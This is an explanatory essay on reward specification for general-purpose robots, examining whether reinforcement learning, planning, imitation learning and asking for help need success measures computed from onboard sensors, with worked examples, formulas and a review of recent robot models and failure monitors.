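# Reward specification for general-purpose robots: judging success across environments, objects and tasks from onboard sensors

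## The argument and the terms it uses

In robot learning, reward specification means telling a robot what counts as doing its task. For a factory robot with a single job, engineers can build checks into the workstation, such as a switch that closes when the part drops into its slot or a scale that reads the right weight. A general-purpose robot, intended for many different tasks in places and with objects nobody prepared it for, can't rely on such checks. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, argued that such a robot still needs a measure of its own success that works in new environments, with new objects and on new tasks, and that it can compute from the sensors it carries.

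Success can be hard to judge even in ordinary chores. Suppose someone asks a home robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet it has never seen. The robot has cameras on its head and wrist and sensors in its joints. It reaches for the handle, closes its gripper and pulls. The middle drawer may now be open. But the gripper may have slipped off the handle, so the arm finished the pull holding nothing. The drawer may have come out two centimetres and jammed, or come out fully and rolled shut when the robot let go. Or the robot may have opened the top drawer instead, which is a wrong-object failure, meaning that it performed the requested action on a different object.

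A person standing next to the robot could see whether the drawer had opened, and a researcher in a laboratory could attach a position sensor to measure how far it had moved. In the kitchen, the robot has only its own sensors, and the wrist camera may show little besides the gripper. If its success measure produces a false positive by scoring the jammed drawer as a success, the robot will go on to try to fetch the whisk from a drawer it cannot get into.

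### Policies, rewards and returns

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns what the robot observes into actions. Today it is usually a neural network. At each time step $t$, the robot receives an observation $o_t$ (its camera images and joint readings) and takes an action $a_t$ (a small movement of the arm or gripper). The state $s_t$ is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including facts the cameras may miss, such as how far the drawer has slid or whether it has a lock. A simulator has the exact state, and an instrumented laboratory can measure parts of it. This information is called privileged state because a robot in someone's home does not have it. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, recorded as a sequence of observations and actions.

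A reward function $R$ assigns a number $r_t$ to what the robot does at each step, and learning or planning then tries to make the total large. For an attempt of $T$ steps that total is the return,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Say the robot earns a reward of 1 at the moment the drawer comes open and 0 at every other step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, opening it at step 100 gives a return of about 0.37 and opening it at step 200 about 0.13, so the quicker policy scores better. With $\gamma = 1$ the two would tie.

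These pieces form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of sets of states $S$ and actions $A$, transition probabilities $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor, a horizon $T$ or both. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

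Chen and colleagues define one such process for each task the robot is to do, with a fixed horizon and no discount factor. For a given robot, these processes share the same states, actions and physics, and only the reward function $R_i$ changes with the task $i$. For example, opening the middle drawer and closing it involve the same kitchen and the same arm. In this formalism the two tasks differ only in $R$, so a robot with the wrong reward function is doing a different task.

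The model fits real robots only approximately. Chen and colleagues treat camera images as the states, although an image can leave out part of the scene. They also point out that the reward for many tasks is not Markovian, because whether a robot has moved two objects apart, for example, depends on how close together they were at the start. They therefore let the reward depend on the last $H$ time steps, where $H$ is smaller than $T$. The same is true of the drawer task, since one picture of an open drawer cannot show whether the robot opened it or it was already open.

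Engineers have traditionally written reward functions by hand. A post from the Stanford AI Lab on the same research uses a cabinet to explain why this is hard. The formula has to balance moving towards the handle, grasping it and gradually opening the cabinet, and it has to strike that balance for cabinets in general. The alternative is a reward model, a trained model that estimates reward from observations and a description of the task:

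$$\hat{r}_t = R_\theta(o_{0:t},\, g).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights learned in training, $o_{0:t}$ for the observations up to time $t$, and $g$ for the task description. The description can be a sentence, a picture of the goal or a demonstration. Chen and colleagues used a video of a person doing the task.

Three more terms are easy to run together. A success measure is any signal of whether, or how far, the robot has accomplished the task. A progress score is a graded success measure: it puts a number on how much of the task the robot has completed. A value is the reward a policy can expect to collect from the present moment on,

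$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k \,\middle|\, s_t\right],$$

which makes it a forecast, where a success measure is a verdict.

When the gripper has just closed on the handle of the middle drawer and the drawer is still shut, a yes-or-no success measure gives 0, while a progress score might give 0.5. The value depends on the policy controlling the robot. In the same scene, it could be 0.9 for a policy that nearly always completes the pull and 0.2 for one whose grip tends to slip. People call all of these "reward". In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods and found the word used for success probabilities, completion percentages and expected returns.

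### The argument in three premises

Chen and colleagues present their argument in two sentences of their abstract and repeat most of it in the first paragraph of their introduction. Its premises are as follows.

1. Reinforcement learning, planning and knowing when to ask for help each need a success measure.
2. A general-purpose robot meets new environments, new objects and new tasks, so its success measure must hold there too.
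3. Outside the laboratory, the robot has only its onboard sensors from which to compute the measure.

Therefore a general-purpose robot needs a general reward function that it can compute from its own sensors.

The activities in premise 1 have little in common except that each requires the robot to tell better outcomes from worse. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries things, collects reward and adjusts its policy to collect more. After a hundred pulls at the drawer, it needs to know which ones worked. In planning, the robot predicts where many sequences of actions would lead, scores the predictions and carries out the best sequence, so it needs to know which of a hundred imagined pulls would work. To ask for help, the robot needs to know that the pull it just made failed or that its next one probably will.

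Premise 2 concerns the range of environments, objects and tasks. The Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of a home robot that sets the dining table, which would be impractical to retrain at length for each new dish, piece of cutlery or dining room. The environment, object and task can also change independently. Another kitchen with different lighting is a new environment, a cabinet with recessed grips instead of handles is a new object, and "take out the whisk" is a new task. A success measure could work well in a different kitchen and still fail to detect that a whisk has been taken out.

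In premise 3, Chen and colleagues use "onboard sensors" to mean mainly ordinary colour cameras. This excludes the position sensor on the drawer and a simulator's exact record of where everything is.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If learning, planning and asking for help did not require a measure of success, there would be no measure to generalise. If the robot only ever faced a short list of tasks in one room, an engineer could write a formula for each. If every home had instruments attached to its furniture, the robot would not have to rely on cameras to judge success.

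There is also a gap between premises 1 and 3, because a robot may learn in one place and work in another. If it needs a success measure only while learning, and it learns in a simulator, the measure can use privileged state, however little the robot's own cameras show. The conclusion therefore follows only if the robot also needs the measure in the real world, whether to keep learning, to plan, or to recognise that it should stop and call someone.

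Chen and colleagues also word their claim loosely, referring to "some metric of task success or reward" as though the two were interchangeable. A reward function is one kind of success measure, but there are others. A yes or no at the end of an attempt, for example, might be enough for deciding whether to call the owner but give a learning algorithm very little information. An argument that robots need some success measure therefore does not establish that they need a reward function.

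Chen and colleagues do not take up these questions. They assert the premises as motivation and go straight on to their method, a network trained to tell whether two videos show the same task. That is normal for an engineering paper, which has to show that its method works. But the premises have stayed in use longer than the method. Liang and colleagues begin their 2026 survey in much the same way, stating that "every task a policy attempts must also be judged". They give somewhat different reasons for judging: to improve the policy, select its training data and monitor its execution. They also give a version of premise 2, that the labour of writing rewards by hand grows with every task that a general policy adds.

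### General-purpose robots in late 2026

In 2021, Chen and colleagues described the generalist robot as a long-standing goal that was still "out of reach". It is now at least a product category. On 10 November, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Such a model is a network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into motor commands. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes one model that controls machines from tabletop robots to full humanoids, including hands with 22 degrees of freedom. According to developer figures reported in Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, and success rates rose by between 30% and 100% over earlier models. On Mercedes-Benz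 production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with 96% success, in what is so far a proof of concept.

Factories are an easier setting than homes. For homes, the more telling claim is in *π0.7* (2026), where Physical Intelligence reports that its model follows new commands and performs tasks absent from its training data, such as operating unfamiliar kitchen appliances. Since October, the company has let outside users fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots, so the models will be used in rooms the company has never seen. Progress has also been faster than the roboticist Benjie Holson expected. He thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots beat his published set of household challenges for humanoids within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid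 robots*. Robots still lack dexterity, though. Reporting on the July release that preceded Gemini Robotics 2.5, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted that DeepMind's own figures showed the robots were slow, and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

Developers already build some form of success measure into these systems. In that July release, a separate reasoning model plans the steps of a job lasting several minutes, tracks progress until the robot has finished and corrects course if a step fails (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Liang and colleagues note that success detection is among that model's advertised specialties. At the Mercedes-Benz success rate of 96%, about one attempt in 25 fails, and if the robot cannot tell which one, somebody has to check all 25.

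## Whether learning and planning need a success measure

Reinforcement learning needs a reward by definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the aim of a generalist agent as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward across environments $e$ and tasks $g$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

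Without $r_g$, there is nothing to sum. A constant reward doesn't help either. If every step earns $c$, every policy has a total reward of $cT$, so a policy that opens the drawer scores the same as one that waves the arm aimlessly.

The learning rule leads to the same result. Policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, adjust the policy's weights $\psi$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t \, \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(a_t \mid o_{0:t}, g)\right],$$

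where $G_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards. In words, the algorithm makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If the same reward follows every action, the adjustments cancel out on average and the policy doesn't improve. An engineer could substitute some other signal, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but the robot would then learn to reach unfamiliar states and would open the drawer only by accident.

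Zhu assumes that the reward is given, and adds in a footnote that designing one is a separate engineering problem, since a robot's reward may also cover execution time, energy use and safety. On a real robot, somebody has to design the reward, and the training loop then uses it in several places.

### Where a training loop uses the measure

The most obvious use of a success measure is to score a finished rollout. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that improves by practising on real robots. According to reading notes by a blogger who writes as FF, each episode is labelled a success or a failure. Every step before the last earns −1, and the last step earns 0 after a success or $-C$ after a failure. If $C$ is 500, a drawer opened in 200 steps gives a return of −199, and a failed pull of the same length gives −699. Nearly all the steps earn the same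 reward, so the policy learns what to do only from the label and the length of the attempt.

The second use of a success measure is determining when a rollout ends, which sets its length. If the drawer opens at step 200 but the recording continues to a time limit of 600, the return is −599, and a quick attempt scores no better than a slow one. The measure, or a person watching, therefore has to detect success while the robot is still moving.

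A robot practising a task such as opening a drawer needs the scene reset before each new attempt. AIhub's *The Ingredients of Real World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that earlier projects installed equipment around the robot to reset the scene and supply the reward. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) did without much of that equipment because the end of one task is often the start of another. After the robot inserts an object, for example, the scene is ready for a policy that removes it. Trained success detectors were used to determine from the state of the table which policies could run next. If a detector wrongly reported that an insertion had succeeded, the robot would try to remove an object it had never inserted.

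The last use is relabelling old data. RoboCat takes its instructions as pictures of the goal. The robot did reach the scene in the final image of any rollout, so that image can serve as the rollout's goal. This is called hindsight relabelling. It requires no judgement of success, and even a failed attempt becomes a correct example of how to reach some scene. But Bousmalis and colleagues also wanted the robot to learn that many different pictures can represent the same task, so they paired a successful rollout with the final image of another successful rollout of that task. They found the successes with detectors trained on episodes where crowd workers had marked the moment of completion. For the final evaluation, they counted successes by hand, for accuracy.

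### Planning with predicted video

A robot that plans can work without learning from reward, because it compares actions before taking them. Chen and colleagues tested their reward function on such a robot. They gave it a video $d$ of a human doing the task and a separate network $p_\phi$, trained to predict what the camera would show after a given series of movements. They chose the movements with a search procedure called the cross-entropy method.

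1. Sample $N$ sequences of $H$ actions each, $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(N)}$, from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.
2. For each sequence, predict the images that would result, $\tilde{s}^{(i)} \sim p_\phi(\,\cdot \mid s_0, a^{(i)})$, starting from the current image $s_0$.
3. Score each predicted video with the reward model, $R_\theta(\tilde{s}^{(i)}, d)$.
4. Keep the $K$ sequences with the highest scores and reset $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ to the mean and variance of those $K$.
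5. Repeat from step 1 a few times, then carry out the best sequence.

Only the third step depends on the task. The video predictor is the same whether the robot must open the drawer or close it, and without scores the planner would have no basis for choosing among the $N$ predicted futures.

In a small example, three candidate sequences each close the gripper at a different height above the centre of the middle handle and then pull.

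| Sequence | Height | Predicted outcome | Accurate scores | Scores with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 cm | Middle drawer opens | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 4 cm | Gripper misses the handle, arm pulls back empty | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| C | 16 cm | Top drawer opens | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With accurate scores, the planner picks A. Suppose instead that the reward model wrongly scores B highest because the arm makes the same backward movement as the person in the video. The planner then picks B and the drawer stays shut, even though the video predictions and the other two scores are correct. Refitting makes this worse. If the planner keeps only the highest-scoring sequence ($K = 1$) and samples again close to it, its next candidates will cluster around 4 cm, where the gripper misses the handle.

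A planner only needs its scores to rank the best outcome first. In the example, if B had scored 0.75, the error would have been large but harmless, because A would still have scored higher. Adding 0.1 to every score would not change the choice either. A training loop that has to end a rollout or label it needs more than a ranking, because it must determine whether 0.80 means that the drawer is open.

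Older planning methods also need a judgement of success. In classical planning, a program represents the world as a list of facts, such as "the middle drawer is shut" and "the gripper is empty", and represents each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. The program searches through chains of actions until it reaches a state that passes the goal test, here "the middle drawer is open". This test is a yes-or-no success measure applied to imagined states, and without it the program would not know when to stop searching. Bousmalis and colleagues define their tasks similarly. "Insert the apple into the bowl" means any state with the apple inside the bowl, and an episode succeeds if its last state belongs to that set. They include only tasks whose success can be judged from the end state. Unlike a classical planner, which already has a list of facts to check, a robot must first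 use its cameras to work out which facts are true.

One kind of planning does not need a success measure. Zhu describes world-action models, which learn to predict future observations and actions together. A model trained on recordings of people opening drawers can generate a likely next few seconds of a drawer opening, along with the movements that go with it. The robot then carries out those movements without comparing them with alternatives. In effect, it is imitating the people in the recordings, and imitation is the main objection to the premise that learning and planning need a success measure.

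### Imitation learning as an objection

Many of the strongest robot policies have learned mainly by copying. In imitation learning, the developer collects a dataset $D$ of demonstrations, often by having people steer the robot by remote control, and trains the policy to predict what the demonstrator did next:

$$\max_\psi \sum_{(o,\,a,\,g) \in D} \log \pi_\psi(a_t \mid o_{0:t},\, g).$$

This formula contains no reward. If the people in the recordings grasp the handle and pull, the policy learns to do the same, and it opens drawers even though nothing in the training represented an open drawer as good.

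The method works well enough to make the objection serious. In August 2026 the robotics company Generalist published *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, about a model it had trained for more than eight months on recordings of physical activity. The company's account of that training mentions no reward. To teach the model a new task, a user places one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its 30-second memory, and the model attempts the task straight away. Across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of wallets, it succeeded 59% of the time. After ten small updates to its weights, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%.

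Defenders of the premise can point out that choosing demonstrations already involves judging success. A person who drops a cup while recording, for example, will usually throw the recording away. RoboCat learns by predicting recorded actions, as the formula above describes, yet it needed success detectors as soon as it began to collect its own training data. The argument is weaker for GEN-1.5, because Generalist trained it on randomly chosen stretches of activity from homes, warehouses and factories and describes no step in which anyone sorted the successes from the failures. But people at work mostly finish what they start and correct their mistakes as they go, so the workers who made the recordings had already done most of the judging. The user who picks a demonstration for a new task is also judging success, since a clip of someone failing to open a jar would presumably be a poor way to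 teach the task.

Developers also need to know whether the finished policy works. During training, Generalist tracked its model's error in predicting the next action in held-out recordings. That error shows how closely the model follows human behaviour, but not whether the robot opened the jar. Somebody or something had to judge the attempts to produce the figures of 59% and 83%. Evaluation therefore does need a success measure, but the judge can be an engineer who watches ten tasks in a laboratory, rather than a reward function that the robot computes from its own cameras.

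The most serious difficulty for imitation is improving on the demonstrator. According to *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning*, a research overview, a policy that copies people is limited by their ability and inherits their inefficiencies and occasional errors. But a policy can outdo the demonstrations of one task by drawing on what it has learned from other tasks. Generalist fine-tuned its model on demonstrations of someone sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When researchers gave the model a dustpan instead, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, which the fine-tuning demonstrations had not shown.

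Physical Intelligence reports that demonstrations alone easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but rarely one that succeeds every time. The policy makes a small mistake, such as closing the gripper slightly off centre, and ends up in a situation a little different from any in its training data. There it is more likely to make a bigger mistake, so errors compound. The policy's own attempts contain the experience it needs to learn to recover, but copying all of them would teach it to repeat its mistakes. Learning from them therefore requires a way to judge which attempts, and which parts of them, are worth repeating.

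π\*0.6 gets this information in two ways. A person can take over when the robot goes wrong and show it how to recover, and the robot can learn from how each episode turned out. *π\*0.6* (2025), the technical paper on the same model, describes a loop in which the team deploys the policy on a task, collects both kinds of data, and retrains a value function on them. The value function estimates how many steps remain until success, as a negative number, and so lets the team trace a failure back to its cause.

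Suppose the robot is about to pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine, and the value is −200. The grasp takes 20 steps, at a cost of 20. The usual way of measuring how good those actions were is the advantage, which adds the reward collected along the way to the change in value:

$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+19} r_k + V(s_{t+20}) - V(s_t).$$

A clean grasp that brings the value to −150 has an advantage of −20 − 150 + 200 = 30. A crooked grasp that will make the portafilter hard to insert might bring the value to −500, for an advantage of −320. The robot may not fail until much later, when it tries to insert the portafilter, but the drop in value shows that the grasp was the mistake. Physical Intelligence then trains the policy on both good and bad actions, with each action labelled as good or bad, and gives it the "good" label as an input when the robot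 is working. The policy still learns to predict recorded actions, but a judgement of success now determines how each one is labelled.

In espresso making, this practice more than doubled both the success rate and the number of drinks completed per hour. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because the practice data included human corrections as well as outcomes. But corrections also depend on judging success, since a person has to see that the robot is going wrong before taking over.

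Generalist's own products follow a similar pattern. In April 2026, four months before the one-shot results, the company released *GEN-1*, a model that averaged 99% success on a handful of tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, against 64% for its predecessor. The company lists reinforcement learning among the ingredients and says learning from experience is one reason the model can work faster than its demonstrations. It doesn't report how much of the gain came from reward and how much from better pretraining. GEN-1.5, which relied only on imitation, reached lower success rates on different tasks with far less data for each, and Generalist presents its one-shot skills as a starting point for later refinement. Physical Intelligence gives reinforcement learning a similar role in *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026). Picking up a screwdriver may be easy, but the company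 expects a robot to refine skills such as quickly lining it up with a tiny screw by trying and observing the result.

These systems don't rule out reaching 99% by imitation alone, which might be possible if enough people corrected enough mistakes. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder considers that untenable because people would have to repeat the whole process for every new task. He proposes reinforcement learning in simulation instead.

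### Leaving the reward to simulation

Vedder expects robot learning to repeat the history of large language models. Developers first trained those models to imitate text, ran into reliability problems, and then added reinforcement learning on tasks where they could score the result. For robots, he predicts large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulators modelled on real scenes. If he is right, the reward might be needed only in simulation, and the gap in Chen and colleagues' argument would be real.

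Simulation makes the reward much easier to compute. USC RASC's *From Generalists to Specialists*, a post from a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, notes that reinforcement learning in simulation commonly relies on privileged information that is unavailable in the real world. For the drawer task, the reward could be one line of code that returns 1 once the middle drawer has slid out more than 20 centimetres. It would return 0 for the slipped gripper, the jammed drawer and the wrong drawer.

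The trained policy still has to work from real sensors. Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on robot learning, teaches one solution for walking robots, which is to train two policies. A "teacher" learns by reinforcement learning with access to almost all of the simulator's data, including contact forces and terrain. A "student" learns to imitate the teacher using only readings that the real robot will have. Menlo's *From Walking to Flipping* applies the same idea to handling objects. The company trained a teacher in 16,384 simulated environments at once on a single graphics processor, trained a camera-based student to copy it, and put only the student on the robot. The student never received a reward, so a robot's skill can come from reinforcement learning even though the deployed robot has no way of telling whether it has, for example, opened a drawer.

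Policies can also be evaluated in simulation. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) reports that policies trained entirely in simulation worked directly on several kinds of robot, and that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on the real robots and where they would fail.

The main doubt about this approach is how many tasks it will cover. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the result to a real one without changes, but that the strategy works less well for many other tasks. In 2020 AIhub warned that building a new simulation for every task and environment could become prohibitively expensive. World Labs is trying to remove that expense by reconstructing a real task once and then automatically varying the objects,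 clutter, lighting and physics. Someone must still record the robot, its surroundings and demonstrations of the task for each reconstruction, so the policy will work in an unrecorded kitchen only if that kitchen is similar enough to the simulated ones.

Privileged state also doesn't define success, so someone has to do that for every task in the training set. A simulator can report the position of every point on a T-shirt, for example, but someone still has to decide how straight the edges must be for the shirt to count as folded.

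It also doesn't help much with planning on the job. A planner compares the actions available now, with this drawer in its current position. The robot could simulate the kitchen on the spot and apply the one-line reward there, but it would have to build the simulation from its own camera images. If the images don't show that the drawer is jammed, the simulated drawer will slide open and the planner will choose to pull.

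### What is necessary

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function for as long as the learning lasts, though not necessarily on the robot or in the real world. Planning needs a success measure when the robot searches among possible outcomes, and the robot must be able to score those outcomes when it acts. Imitation learning can produce a capable robot without a reward function, but it still relies on demonstrators who mostly succeed and on someone who checks whether the robot does too.

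Every method therefore needs someone or something to judge success at some stage. This is a much weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion. The judge might be a teleoperator, an annotator or a line of simulator code, and might no longer be involved by the time the robot reaches a customer.

Their conclusion therefore depends on whether robots will still be learning or planning once they are at work. Physical Intelligence is counting on them to keep learning. It expects that, as robots spread, their own experience could become the largest source of training data and might eventually take them past human performance. People could hardly judge all of that experience, because a thousand home robots making 200 attempts a day each would produce 200,000 rollouts a day, in rooms where the company had installed no sensors.

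## Knowing when to ask for help

Suppose an owner tells a robot to open the cabinet drawer. The robot might need help for three reasons. It may have pulled and found the drawer still shut. Its gripper may be closing off-centre, so the pull will probably fail. Or the cabinet may have several drawers, and the robot can't tell which one the owner means. Chen and colleagues do not separate these cases in their claim about asking for help, although each requires a different judgement.

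A success measure can tell the robot that an attempt has failed, and a value can warn it that one is about to. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the value is exactly the chance of success:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = P_\pi(\text{success} \mid s_t).$$

Neither approach helps when the instruction itself is in doubt, because both take the task description as given. A reward model that checks for "the drawer is open" could give the maximum reward for any open drawer, including one the owner wanted shut.

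### The cost of asking

Let $p$ be the robot's chance of success if it carries on alone, $C_F$ the cost of a failure and $C_A$ the cost of asking. If help always leads to success, carrying on costs $(1-p)\,C_F$ on average, so the robot should ask when

$$(1-p)\,C_F > C_A, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{C_A}{C_F}.$$

If the penalty is 20 for failing and 2 for asking, the robot should ask whenever its chance of success is below 0.9. The expected penalty for carrying on is 1 when the chance of success is 0.95, which is lower than the penalty for asking, but it rises to 4 when the chance is 0.8. For a task where the penalty for failing is only 4, the threshold falls to 0.5, so the robot should ask less readily about a stuck drawer than about a full glass.

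Help doesn't always work. For example, there is no point in calling the owner about a locked drawer if they have lost the key. If $p_H$ is the chance of success with help, the robot should ask when $p_H - p > C_A/C_F$. This threshold is 0.1 with the original costs.

The rule compares $p$ with a fixed number, so $p$ has to be calibrated. For example, about 90% of the attempts given a probability of 0.9 should succeed. Suppose a home robot makes 200 attempts a day, 150 easy ones with a 0.98 chance of success and 50 hard ones with a 0.80 chance. The table shows the results of using three different sets of estimates.

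| Estimates (easy, hard) | Result | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.80 | Asks about the hard attempts | 160 |
| 0.99, 0.95 | Never asks | 260 |
| 0.85, 0.50 | Always asks | 400 |

All three sets rank the easy attempts above the hard ones, which would be enough for a planner, but only the calibrated set leads the robot to ask for help at the right times. Engineers can still use a score that only ranks attempts if they record many outcomes and find the score below which fewer than 90% of attempts succeed. This requires labelled attempts, and the cut-off may be wrong in a different kitchen.

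### Asking when the robot is uncertain

In a rival approach, the robot asks for help when the model that chooses its actions is uncertain, and no reward is used. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced KnowNo, which applies this idea to robots whose plans come from a large language model.

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
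2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning unreliable confidence scores into sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate. Researchers collect $N$ example situations $x_i$ and mark the correct option $y_i$ in each. They then record how much probability the language model $f$ failed to give that option:

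$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}.$$

For a target failure rate $\epsilon$, they sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, called $\hat q$. The program then keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.

With 400 examples and a target of 85% success, the cut-off comes from the 341st score. If that score is 0.70, the cut-off is 0.30. Someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" with two bowls on the counter. If the language model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both stay in the set and the robot asks for help. If it gives them 0.92 and 0.04, only the plastic bowl stays in the set and the robot picks it up.

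The guarantee holds if the new situation comes from the same distribution as the examples, because its score is then equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions. The correct option stays in the set if the score falls in the first 341, which has a probability of 341/401, or about 85%. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter version that holds for one particular set of examples. The language model's own probabilities need not be calibrated, because a worse model produces a lower cut-off and more questions. In a test with kitchen tasks, the program asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5, and the rate of correct plans stayed above the target with both.

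The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, not the movements that follow. In the kitchen, a real robot using KnowNo had a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, below the 85% target. Ren and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, which assumes the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. The guarantee also assumes the person answers correctly and new situations resemble the calibration examples. The researchers suggest collecting the examples in the user's home, although labelling 400 of them took 1.5 to 4 hours.

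KnowNo also lets the user set a target success rate, but not how serious each mistake is. With a target of 85%, misplacing a spoon counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, and the robot could meet the target by nearly always succeeding at some tasks and often failing at others.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extended the method to the robot's movements. The system samples ten action sequences from the policy, predicts the outcome of each with a learned video model, and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes. A second vision-language model then picks the descriptions that fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. After conformal calibration, the robot acts if a single sequence remains, asks a question if several options remain, and asks someone to take the controls if only "none of the above" remains.

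With Yuan and colleagues' method, people had to intervene for 6% of the steps in a task where a real robot put a cup into one of two bins, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the policy triggered the request. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Yuan and colleagues count a spoken question as a single step of intervention. Their system also still needs a measure of success, because once it had to cover the robot's movements as well as its plans, it had to judge imagined outcomes against the instruction, as a planner does.

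A simpler option is to measure how much the policy's proposed actions vary, though Yuan and colleagues point out that this variation is an imperfect sign of failure. The policy may propose different actions because there are two good ways to grasp a cup, and it may also consistently propose reaching for the wrong cup.

### Detecting failure during a rollout

Since 2025, much of the work on asking for help has concerned runtime monitors, programs that watch a rollout and raise an alarm when the robot seems to be failing. In their survey of reward models, Liang and colleagues distinguish monitors that read the policy's internal activations from monitors that watch the execution from outside. Internal activations can reveal a failure before it is visible in the scene, but engineers have to refit the monitor for each policy, while an external monitor can work with any policy.

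*SAFE* (2025) trains a monitor on the internal activations of a vision-language-action model during successful and failed rollouts. The monitor outputs a single failure score, and conformal prediction sets the threshold for an alarm. After an alarm, the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does not need failed rollouts. It raises an alarm when the policy's activations differ from those on its training data, or when its successive plans for the same moment are inconsistent.

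Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, use an even simpler signal. They take successful demonstrations and label each moment with the fraction of the time remaining, which falls from 1 to 0. They then fit a linear formula that predicts this fraction from the policy's activations. During a new rollout, the monitor compares the prediction with a schedule based on the average length of a success:

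$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right),$$

where $\hat\zeta_t$ is the predicted fraction remaining and $\mu_T$ the average length. If successful pulls take 200 steps on average and the formula still gives 0.9 at step 100, the robot is 0.4 behind schedule. The alarm goes off when the lag passes a threshold.

On 600 simulated rollouts of six tasks, half of them failures, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.909. This is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success, and guessing would give 0.5. Robometer, a general reward model with four billion parameters, estimates both progress and the probability of success from video. Its progress score reached an AUROC of 0.779 as released and 0.922 after further training on these tasks. On a real arm, where the researchers scored individual moments instead of whole rollouts, the probe reached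 0.78, against 0.70 and 0.75 for the two versions of Robometer. Results for single tasks were erratic, since each had only 20 rollouts. On the coffee-bean pouring task, the probe scored 0.26 after training on all six tasks but 0.84 when that task was left out of its training.

Robometer's probability of success did much worse than its progress score, with an AUROC of 0.514 in simulation, where 0.5 is chance. Its developers intended the probability mainly for the end of a rollout. When a robot is opening a drawer, for example, the drawer is not yet open halfway through a good pull, so a low probability of success is no sign of trouble. A score that judges finished rollouts well can therefore be nearly useless for predicting partway through whether a rollout will succeed.

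AUROC measures only ranking. When Bhardwaj and colleagues set the alarm to interrupt 5% of the successes, the probe had caught 19% of the failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end. A probe that tracks the policy's internal estimate of progress would presumably also miss the failure when a robot opens the wrong drawer at the expected pace.

These monitors suggest that a robot may not need a general reward function to know when to ask for help, since a linear probe fitted to one policy can match a large reward model. But the probe still outputs a progress score and depends on demonstrations that someone knew were successful.

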